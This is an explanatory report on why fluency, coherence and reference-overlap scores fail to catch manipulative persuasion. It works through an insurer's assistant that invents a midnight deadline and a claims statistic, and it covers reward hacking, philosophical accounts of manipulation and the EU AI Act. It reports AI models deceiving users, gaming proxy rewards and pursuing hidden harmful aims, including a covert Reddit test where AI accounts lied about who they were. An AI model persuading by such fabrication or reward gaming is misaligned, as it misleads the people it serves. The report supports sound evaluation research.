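# How fluency and coherence scores can reward manipulative text in models trained to persuade

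## What is the failure, and which terms does it need?

Developers of conversational AI often score a model's text on whether its sentences are natural and grammatical (fluency), follow from one another (coherence) and answer the question (relevance). These scores help developers compare finished systems, and developers can also use them in training to adjust a model towards text that scores well. This is a problem when the model's job is to persuade, as with sales assistants, fundraising bots and campaign chatbots, because the scores don't measure deceit or pressure, and a message that persuades by either can still score well.

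An insurer might have a sales assistant on its website. A customer renewing a home policy asks whether accidental damage cover is worth having. The assistant could answer: "Accidental damage cover adds £4 a month to your policy. It pays up to £5,000 for sudden mishaps, such as paint spilled on a carpet, and you pay the first £150 of each claim. You can add it today or at any later date, so you have time to compare it with the cost of a repair."

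Or it might answer: "Accidental damage cover adds £4 a month to your policy. It pays for sudden mishaps, such as paint spilled on a carpet, and 68% of homes in your street claimed for one last year. You can add it at this price only until midnight, so it makes sense to decide now."

Suppose the honest answer gives the real terms, so there is no midnight deadline, and suppose nobody has counted claims in the customer's street. The model then made up both the deadline and the number of claims. But both answers use three sentences to cover the price, what the cover pays for and when the customer can buy it, in that order. Both are also grammatical and address the question, so an evaluator who marks only fluency, relevance and order has no grounds for preferring either.

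Let f(x) stand for everything about the form of a text x, and let the score be S(x) = g(f(x)), where g is any rule for turning those features into a number. If f has the same value for both answers, so does S, whatever g is. The answers differ because of a fact about the insurer's terms and records, which f(x) does not contain. Real texts never match perfectly in form, so a real score would differ slightly between these two. But that difference would come from something like sentence length or an unusual word and could favour either answer, so if the honest answer scored higher, it would be by luck and not because it was honest.

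This report calls a score of this kind a surface measure, because it depends on the form of a text (fluency, coherence, relevance, overlap with a reference text) and not on whether the text is true or fair to the reader. A reader needs information from outside the text, in this case the policy document, to catch the false deadline or to notice that the pressuring answer leaves out the £5,000 limit and the £150 excess. The omission is, if anything, harder to catch, because it involves no false statement.

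Both answers are persuasion, because both try to affect what the customer believes or does. Only the one with the made-up deadline is manipulation, which works by bypassing or weakening the reader's ability to reason. A message can be manipulative even when it serves a good cause. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational persuasion research, reproduces a sample anti-smoking message which warns that a single puff can instantly cause irreversible brain damage. The taxonomy behind the example classifies it as false information, in the same list as logical and emotional appeals, and the message is as fluent as the examples around it.

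### Models, rewards and proxies

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, such as transcripts of successful sales calls. Firms often call everything after the initial training "post-training".

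Unlike training a model to imitate transcripts, reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The model writes several replies to the same customer, each reply is given a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward replies more likely. The reward can come from any source, such as whether the customer bought the cover, a star rating, or a formula for fluency. Training uses only that number, so anything it leaves out has no direct influence on what the model learns.

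People cannot rate the millions of replies that such training may need, so developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to rate them instead. They collect preference data, which are pairs of replies to the same prompt with a record of which one a person preferred, and train the reward model to give the preferred reply the higher score. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their taste. If raters tended to prefer the insurance answer with the 68% figure because it sounded better informed, the reward model will tend to favour replies like it.

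A judge model is a language model that scores or labels another model's text, usually under written instructions such as "rate this reply for coherence from 1 to 10". Bozdag and colleagues describe the growing use of judge models to score argument strength, detect manipulative rhetoric and decide who won a persuasive exchange, but they warn that the judges are unreliable at some of these tasks and can be persuaded themselves. A judge instructed to rate only coherence is a surface measure, because it scores form. If it were also given the policy document and instructed to check each claim against it, it could in principle catch the false deadline.

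All these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The insurer wants (on a charitable reading) customers who understand their cover and need it. What it can count is sales and ratings. Reward hacking is what happens when training raises the proxy at the expense of the goal, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. Write π for a policy, meaning a model's rule for choosing what to do, and J(π) for the average total reward that the policy earns. Two reward functions, say a proxy and the true goal, are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

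J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, a switch from π to π′ looks like progress on the proxy and is a step backwards on the goal.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values the work at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, this reversal can't happen. A proxy can therefore sometimes leave things out safely, in this house as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it counts. A fluency score for an insurance assistant fails that test badly, since a customer would gladly give up a little smoothness for the true terms.

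Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy is hackable if it disagrees with the goal about at least one pair of policies. The definition makes no assumption about the path that training takes, so a hackable proxy may still do no harm in a given run. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to something one can observe. It compares the optimised policy with the model before optimisation (the base policy), and counts the result as reward hacking when the optimised policy earns less true reward. For the insurer, this means comparing the assistant's answers before and after training and asking whether the older version served customers better.

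### Three claims that need different evidence

Worries about fluent manipulation tend to run three claims together.

The detection claim is that surface measures fail to pick out manipulative text. A researcher can test it without training a model, by writing matched pairs like the two insurance answers, scoring them, and checking whether the honest ones score better more often than chance would predict.

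The persuasion claim is that rewarding a model for changing minds makes it manipulate more. Matched pairs can't test this because the claim is about the effect of training. The test requires a persuasion-tuned model, meaning a language model trained further so that its text changes what people (or simulated people) believe or do. Researchers can then count the false statements and pressure tactics in its output and compare them with those from the same model before the extra training. A better comparison would be a copy given an equal amount of training on an unrelated reward, because any further training may change a model's behavior.

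The fluency claim is that rewarding a model only for fluency or coherence, and not for changing minds, also increases manipulation. This would be the most surprising and far-reaching of the claims, since it would apply to ordinary assistants that no one meant to be persuasive. It is also hard to test, because the reward must not depend on how persuasive the text is, and a rater who finds a text convincing may well call it coherent too.

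Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose a score gives both insurance answers 9 out of 10. That supports the detection claim, but not the fluency claim, because training on the score would not push the model towards either answer. To support the fluency claim, manipulative text would have to score higher on average. Now suppose an insurer rewards both completed sales and fluency, and the assistant starts to invent deadlines. The sales reward could be the whole cause, with the fluency score only failing to penalise the invented deadlines. The remedies also differ, since a detection failure calls for an additional check on the text and a bad incentive calls for a different reward.

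### Why the question has become pressing

Language models have become effective persuaders, at least in experiments. The strongest comparison with skilled people so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

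The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all semi-finalists or better at major international competitions and four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21p over the control group, compared with about 7p for the canvassers.

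The researchers favour volume as the explanation for the AI systems' advantage. The systems averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages cannot establish a cause, and the researchers say they cannot tell from their data why more claims persuade more. But readers were evidently a poor safeguard, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with readers' sense that their partner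 had lied or made things up.

None of this bears directly on the three claims, because the systems were general-purpose models told to supply information, not specially trained to persuade, and nobody tested a surface measure. The experiments measure efficacy, meaning how far a text changes beliefs or behaviour, which is separate from propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative tactics. They do show that text can be very persuasive without its readers checking its accuracy.

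Whether this persuasiveness carries over outside experiments is disputed. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, accepts the experimental results but thinks the set-ups are contrived and the sums at stake too small to tell us much about real giving. His best guess is that AI persuasion, broadly understood, falls between the median person and the median professional, because he sees far less influence in the world than the experiments would suggest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that reaching and persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, which is cheaper than the $100 it costs by traditional means, but not by an order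 of magnitude. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, saw no substantially greater potential for large-scale political persuasion than existing methods offer, though they allowed that this could change. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also expect fears about AI persuasion to exceed the reality.

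The Oxford and AI Security Institute team concede part of this. Participants were paid to have conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, which few people would volunteer for. When the researchers followed up with them in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

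Evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 points the same way but is limited. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite Pew Research Center data in which only 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the election. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), analysts and strategists judged that AI-made advertisements, on which sponsors spent at least $187 million, had little effect on voters. These are professional impressions, and they concern advertisements, whereas the experiments tested two-way conversation. Campaigns were still experimenting with such conversation a few days before the vote, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

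Laboratory tests may also understate the danger, because ethics rules keep experimenters from letting a model lie freely. Linch points to a covert test by Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts lied about who they were, including by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, and did better than 98% of users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, paid raters put arguments from the same model, GPT-4o, at around the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is only suggestive.

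The sceptical case is mostly about reach, which is less of an obstacle for the insurer's assistant than for a political campaign. The customer has opened the conversation, wants an answer and may buy within minutes, so the assistant can sell a policy even if its effect on the customer fades by the following spring. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, argue that companies have growing economic incentives to build commercial influence into this kind of exchange.

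## When does persuasion become manipulation?

Most people would call the insurer's made-up midnight deadline manipulation. They would agree less about an assistant that tells the customer only true things but picks the flattering ones, or about a charity that tries to make its readers cry. Anyone who wants to count manipulative messages, or to train a model away from them, has to decide such cases first, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. AI researchers often borrow a version of the first, which defines manipulation as hidden influence, so it needs separate treatment.

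Four examples bring out the differences:

- The insurer's assistant says, truthfully, that accidental damage cover pays up to £5,000. It leaves out that the customer pays the first £150 of each claim.
- A famine charity's chatbot describes one real child's hunger in detail, says openly that it hopes the story will move the reader, and asks for £10.
- A health chatbot tells a smoker that 80% of people who take a certain course are still off cigarettes a year later. Nobody has measured this. The smoker takes the course and quits.
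- The assistant says that the price of the cover ends at midnight, and there is no such deadline.

The table gives the verdict that each account seems to imply.

| Manipulation is... | Selective fact | Charity appeal | Invented statistic | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any non-rational influence | No | Yes | No | Only if it causes panic |
| hidden influence | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
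| inducing a faulty mental state | If the omitted fact matters enough | If the emotion is out of proportion | Yes | Yes |
| pressure short of coercion | No | If it works by guilt | No | Yes |

### The accounts and their troubles

The idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it works. Taken literally, it fits none of the four cases, because in each one somebody reads a message and thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection with a list of ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement, none of which stops deliberation completely.

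A looser reading counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. That includes the charity's honest appeal, graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and a smart suit at a job interview. But it leaves out lies like the insurer's, because a customer who believes that the price ends at midnight, and so decides tonight, has reasoned well from a false premise. This reading therefore isn't much use here.

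Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator uses the target's own ability to reason to make her respond badly to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The smoker is an example of the second, because the 80% figure was not one of the excellent reasons to quit. A workable definition therefore has to include weakening a person's ability to reason as well as bypassing it. But Renzo's approach leaves open which reasons matter (her interests, her beliefs, the demands of morality), and the encyclopedia considers the approach hard to assess until someone settles that.

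*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Deception is one way to manipulate someone, because it plants a false belief, so the statistic and the deadline both count as manipulation. The charity appeal doesn't, because the chatbot says openly what it is doing.

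The selective fact is hard for them to classify. They count framing information to favour one interpretation as a method of manipulation, yet they see nothing manipulative in nutrition labels, which also select information. The customer could find the £150 excess in the policy document, but she would first have to suspect that something was missing, and it is unclear whether that counts as "easily".

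A common objection is that people often manipulate others openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues reply that the manipulator has probably tried to hide the tactic and failed, and that the attempt makes it manipulative. This explains a guilt trip presented as concern, but it hardly explains the teenager's open nagging.

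Radim Belohrad suggests instead that manipulators always hide their real intentions, even when their influence is obvious. But an insurer's sales assistant can manipulate customers with a false deadline even though they all know the insurer wants a sale. A notice reading "this assistant earns money for the insurer" would not reveal that the deadline is false.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something less relevant to the choice. This account handles the examples better than its rivals do. Sorrow at a real famine is appropriate, so the charity isn't manipulative unless it provokes more guilt than the facts warrant. The selective fact is manipulative if it draws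 the customer's attention to the £5,000 limit when the excess matters more to her decision, as it would if she mostly breaks cheap things.

Philosophers who like this approach still disagree about whose standard applies. Suppose a fundraiser believes a false statistic and passes it on. She isn't manipulating anyone by Noggle's 1996 test, because she isn't trying to induce a belief she regards as faulty. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which could make her a manipulator. Anne Barnhill adds that the lapse must be of a kind that is typically against the target's interests, or probably so in the circumstances. The smoker's case becomes debatable on that definition, since the false figure did him good.

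An account based on faulty mental states also leaves out nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, where the target may see everything clearly and give in anyway. The pressure account fits these cases well. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between force and persuasion by reasons. In their example, a patient takes a drug without being convinced he should, because his doctor has made it clear that refusal will upset her.

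A false deadline puts pressure on the customer, but so does a real one. If the insurer's price truly ended at midnight, she would feel the same hurry, and telling her would be a service. Pressure therefore can't be what separates the two messages, and most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow accordingly defined manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The obvious objection is that this definition doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle's 2025 book tries to connect the two by treating all manipulation as inducing a mistake. On this view, people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. The encyclopedia leaves open whether that will convince people.

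Shlomo Cohen has given up on a strict definition of manipulation and treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, that a message can have to a greater or lesser degree. Barnhill suggests, more practically, naming the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. This seems the best advice available for measuring text, because an evaluator can check whether a message states a deadline that does not exist even when they can't determine whether the message is manipulative.

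### Does a good cause change the verdict?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a message manipulates from whether it is wrong to send it, two questions that are easy to confuse in the case of the invented statistic. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance, since an interrogator might manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more popular view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the health chatbot manipulated the smoker, the benefit may have justified it, and a true argument for the course would still have been better.

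Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, build the same separation into a taxonomy for conversations with chatbots. They first judge whether a message is manipulation by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a vulnerability and whether the model tailors it to the person. They then judge whether it is acceptable, partly by whether it serves the user and how easily she can undo the result. In their experiment, some models had hidden aims that were good for the user and others had harmful ones. In one of their examples, a lonely user tells a chatbot that she has no one to talk to. A model with a harmful aim might offer itself as the only place she can turn.

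Without this separation, an evaluator who approves of quitting smoking may pass the 80% figure but fail an equally false figure from an insurer, and the count would then measure the evaluator's opinion of the cause.

### Definitions written for AI

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) needed a definition of manipulation that they could measure, so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* they built on a framework by El-Sayed and colleagues (2024). On their account, rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades the target's ability to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion is not manipulation, because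 it restricts a person's options rather than interfering with how she chooses among them.

The framework's main contribution is to distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, because manipulating someone disrespects their right to think the matter through. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or action in a way that goes against the person's interests. A customer who recognizes that the deadline is false has suffered only process harm, as has the smoker, who was better off afterwards.

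Akbulut and colleagues measure the first by propensity, counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and the second by efficacy. They acknowledge that efficacy is a loose stand-in, because people also change their minds for good reasons. (They found that one doesn't reliably predict the other.)

Their claim that manipulation always does process harm is disputable. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall for manipulation while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing could show that manipulative technology causes a loss of autonomy. Sarah Buss points out that a manipulator usually leaves the target to make her own choice, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. These are fair points about social life in general, but they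 are a weaker defense of the insurer. A customer with a false belief about the price is less able to get what she wants, whether or not that counts as a loss of autonomy.

### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

The word "deliberately" is hard to apply when the manipulator is a language model, because a model that writes "only until midnight" may have no intention in any sense philosophers would accept.

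Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, drop the requirement. They treat manipulation as a property of a model's outputs and make no claim about what the model intends or believes. Citing Akbulut and colleagues, they define it as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. Under this definition, the selective fact counts as manipulation if the missing £150 undermines the customer's decision. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, keep the older elements. They define persuasion as an intentional effort and manipulation as persuasion that covertly exploits the other party's reasoning.

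There are good reasons to look only at outputs. The customer loses the same money whether or not the model knew about the missing deadline. Evaluators can check a text against the facts, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what a language model intends. Ordinary usage is also less strict about intent than some definitions. The encyclopedia notes that young children can manipulate people before they can make complicated plans. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and, without consciously meaning to, makes them feel guilty.

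However, a definition that leaves out the speaker's beliefs and intentions doesn't distinguish lying from being wrong. If the insurer abolished a real deadline last week and forgot to update the assistant's documents, the assistant will keep repeating the old deadline, which is closer to an honest mistake than a lie. Calling this manipulation stretches the word and suggests changing the model's training, when the insurer needs to correct a file.

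Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to draw this line by experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. When a model has made a claim that its evidence does not support, they show it the claim and ask whether it is a true fact about the case. They ask this once on its own and once after replaying the conversation up to the moment before the claim. If the model recognises the claim as unsupported, they call the original statement deception, and if not, hallucination. The method is ingenious, but a model's ability to recognise an unsupported claim when asked does not establish what led it to make the claim.

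In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) discuss four notions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if changing the person would earn it more reward. It has intent if it behaves as if it were pursuing that incentive, so an outsider can look for intent in its behavior. For example, an assistant that invented deadlines only for hesitant customers would give good evidence of intent. Their definition of manipulation requires the system to act as if it were pursuing such an incentive intentionally and covertly. They also discuss harm but do not include it in the definition.

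Michael Klenk proposes a weaker condition, which the encyclopedia also describes. On his view, a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. Claudia Mills had earlier written that, for a manipulator, "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". Klenk's view best fits a model whose reward depends only on whether the customer buys. On this view, the model can be manipulative even if neither it nor its designers want her to believe anything false. It is enough that true and false reasons earn the same reward and that nobody took care to prevent the false ones.

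A definition of manipulation based on the model's output is enough to study whether scores and rewards favour manipulative text, because both depend on what the model writes. Intent matters afterwards, when someone has to choose a remedy or assign blame.

### How definitions become labels

To count manipulation across thousands of conversations, researchers have to turn a definition into labels, and many use lists of persuasion strategies. Zeng and colleagues compiled an influential list in 2024 for a study of how persuasive messages can get language models to break their safety rules. Wei and colleagues extend it by splitting one entry, "exploiting weakness", into three, for a total of 42. They class 31 strategies as aligned, such as logical appeal, expert endorsement and storytelling, and the other 11 as misaligned.

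Four of the misaligned strategies are distortive: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven, which Wei and colleagues call coercive, are threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, belief coercion (dictating what the other party should conclude), authority impersonation and procedural manipulation (misstating the rules of the decision). This is a broader use of "coercive" than in philosophy, since discouraging someone doesn't remove any of her options.

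In the main experiment, one model plays the prosecutor in a historical criminal trial and tries to persuade another model, playing the juror, to convict. A judge model then reads the exchange and marks which strategies appear. Because the prosecutor works from a fixed list of evidence, "false information" can be defined precisely as a claim about the evidence that nothing on the list supports. "Misrepresentation" means distorting an item on the list. Definitions this clear are rare in the field, and they make it possible to count fabrications.

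The aligned list is harder to defend. It includes creating a sense of shortage, appeals to guilt and fear, and time pressure, defined as giving someone limited time and "thereby pressuring someone to make a choice". It also includes priming, which its definition describes as often unconscious. Susser and colleagues would see hidden influence in several of these. The judge model would label the false deadline as time pressure (aligned), but it would add the label of false information (misaligned) only if it could check the insurer's terms. Otherwise, it would treat the assistant's lie as an acceptable technique.

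The list has no clear entry for selective facts. The closest is framing, which is classed as aligned, since misrepresentation requires distorting evidence rather than omitting it. This gap is partly due to the courtroom setting. Wei and colleagues instruct their prosecutor to reveal evidence strategically, so the role involves choosing what to leave out. A defence lawyer can supply the missing facts in a trial, but a customer on an insurer's website has nobody to do this for them.

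The list can also be too strict. Belief coercion includes telling the other party which decision to reach, and Wei and colleagues give "I urge you to update your belief" as an example. Such a request is blunt but neither hidden nor false, and human prosecutors routinely ask for convictions. The reported increase in misaligned strategies after training therefore counts both inventing evidence, which almost everyone would condemn, and asking firmly for a verdict. Counts of fabricated claims are easier to interpret. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy does not cover every form of misaligned persuasion.

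Zaman and colleagues write a separate rule for each task instead of using a list of strategies. In their sales task, a scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program compares the answers with a record of the product's features and defects. The manipulation rate is the share of answers that are misleading or false. This would catch a false deadline if the buyer asked about deadlines, but it would miss an undisclosed defect that none of the five questions covered. In their bargaining task, a model counts as manipulating if it overstates how much it values a resource by more than 10%. Their committee task measures how much a model with a hidden affiliation favours its candidate in a private rating before discussion begins. That may well be bias, but the model has not yet tried to influence anyone, so it would not count as manipulation under any of the four accounts.

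### The test in European law

As adopted in 2024, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets a much higher threshold, banning an AI practice only if it meets several conditions together.

The first concerns the technique, which must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. This overlaps with trickery and with the strict idea of bypassing reason, but the article does not mention pressure as such. The word "purposefully" makes intent relevant.

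The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This is close to the philosophers' idea of damaged reasoning. Because the effect is enough, nobody has to prove that the distortion was intended.

The practice must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If a customer ignores the false deadline, this condition is not met, even though she has suffered what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm.

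Finally, the practice must cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. None of the four examples meets this condition. The false deadline costs the customer £4 a month, the charity appeal costs the reader £10, the missing fact concerns a £150 excess, and the smoker is healthier than before. The same false deadline might meet the condition if it were used to sell a ruinous loan, and other laws, such as those on unfair commercial practices, may forbid it even for the cheap policy.

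Akbulut and colleagues measure harms below the legal threshold because experimenters can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, and because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. The same system can therefore be judged very differently under the two standards. If an assistant invented a deadline in every conversation, it would have the highest possible rate of manipulation when measured by counting manipulative outputs, but its owner might still comply with Article 5(1)(a).

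## What do fluency and coherence scores measure, and what do they miss?

The insurer's false midnight deadline counts as manipulation on most definitions, so it is a fair test case for a score. Some scores miss it because they weren't designed to check facts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of why chatbots write in such a recognisable style, used a judge model to grade texts for fluency and relevance. The fluency rubric covers grammar, coherence and natural phrasing, "without judging whether the response is relevant, factual, or stylistically preferable". The relevance rubric covers topic, genre and instructions. Both leave out factual accuracy by design, which is a problem only if someone takes high marks as evidence that the answer is sound.

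Other scores are supposed to reflect a text's content but miss much of it. These are more likely to mislead a developer, because a high score looks like evidence about the text's claims.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) ),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. Clumsy or ungrammatical text is hard to predict, so developers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency.

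Suppose the insurer's assistant writes a 50-word reply but replaces the true excess of £150 with a false figure to which the scoring model assigns half the probability. If the other words stay equally probable, perplexity rises by a factor of 2^(1/50), or about 1.4%. If the false figure is more common in print, perplexity falls. Perplexity also doesn't penalize leaving the excess out, because it averages only over the words in the reply.

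Perplexity can help detect false statements about famous facts. A model trained on a lot of text about France will assign a low probability to "Lyon" after "the capital of France is". But its training data probably included nothing about when a particular insurer's price expires, so perplexity is unlikely to reveal a false claim about that.

### Overlap with a reference text

BLEU and ROUGE compare a model's text with a reference text, usually one a person wrote for the same purpose. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for summaries. They designed both scores to at least partly measure content, reasoning that a good translation or summary will share many words with an expert's.

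ROUGE-1 counts single words. If a reply has c words, the reference has r words and m of them match, then precision is m/c, recall is m/r, and the usual combined score (their harmonic mean, called F1) is

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (c + r).

BLEU-2 calculates the share of a reply's words that match the reference and the share of its pairs of neighbouring words that match. It multiplies the two shares and takes the square root. If the reply is shorter than the reference, it also multiplies the result by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the reply.

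Suppose the reference is an 18-word sentence by one of the insurer's human agents: "The cover does not pay for wear and tear, and you pay the first £150 of each claim." The assistant might copy it exactly, change the number, drop the "not", or paraphrase it as "Wear and tear is excluded, and the excess on every claim is £150."

| Reply | Words | Matching words | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
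| Exact copy | 18 | 18 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "£150" becomes "£50" | 18 | 17 | 0.944 | 0.913 |
| "not" removed | 17 | 17 | 0.971 | 0.913 |
| True, in other words | 13 | 7 | 0.452 | 0.204 |

Removing the "not" makes the assistant promise to pay for worn-out carpets and lowers the reply's ROUGE score by 3%. The honest rewording lowers the score by more than half. A developer who picked replies by either score would prefer both false replies to the true one.

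The example is short, which if anything makes the measures look more sensitive to errors than they are. A wrong word lowers a reply's score roughly in proportion to its share of the length, so the same false number in a 60-word reply would lower ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02. The references can also be wrong. If the human agent had written the false deadline into the reference, an assistant would score lower for honestly leaving it out.

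BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with the rewording problem. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. It then compares embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when two of them point in the same direction. Recall is

R = (1/r) × Σ (over words x in the reference) of max (over words y in the reply) cos(x, y).

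Recall matches each word in the reference to the most similar word in the reply, then averages the similarity scores. Precision does the same for each word in the reply. "Excluded" can therefore get partial credit for "does not pay", while ROUGE would give it none.

BERTScore can also give "£50" partial credit for matching "£150", because the two figures turn up in the same kinds of sentence and so are likely to have similar embeddings. If their cosine similarity were 0.8 and nothing else changed, the false figure would lower the 18-word reply's score by 0.2/18, or about 0.011, compared with 0.056 on ROUGE-1. (The 0.8 is only an illustration, since the real value depends on the language model.) BERTScore therefore penalizes a false number less than ROUGE-1 does, for the same reason that it penalizes an honest paraphrase less.

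### Repetition, consistency and order

Developers also check whether a chatbot repeats itself. One measure is distinct-n, which Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced in 2015. It is usually the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. No two-word sequence occurs twice in any of the four replies in the table, so all four have a perfect distinct-2 score of 1. A false claim can lower the score only if it repeats a phrase.

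Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, used a related measure while training a chatbot to ask people for donations to Save the Children. They compared the set of words A in each candidate reply with the set B in each earlier sentence, and calculated the Jaccard similarity

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. A candidate with a similarity of 0.5 or more counted as repetition and earned a low reward. On this rule, an insurance assistant that had written "£50" and then corrected itself by giving the same sentence with "£150" would count as repeating itself, with a similarity of 14/16, or 0.875.

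Their chatbot also had a consistency check. It kept a small profile of each speaker, with entries such as whether the user wanted to donate, and treated a candidate reply as inconsistent if it contradicted the profile. "Thanks for your donation" would fail if the user had just refused to give. The check is useful, but it compares the chatbot's statements with the conversation and not with the facts, so an assistant that stuck to its false midnight deadline throughout would pass.

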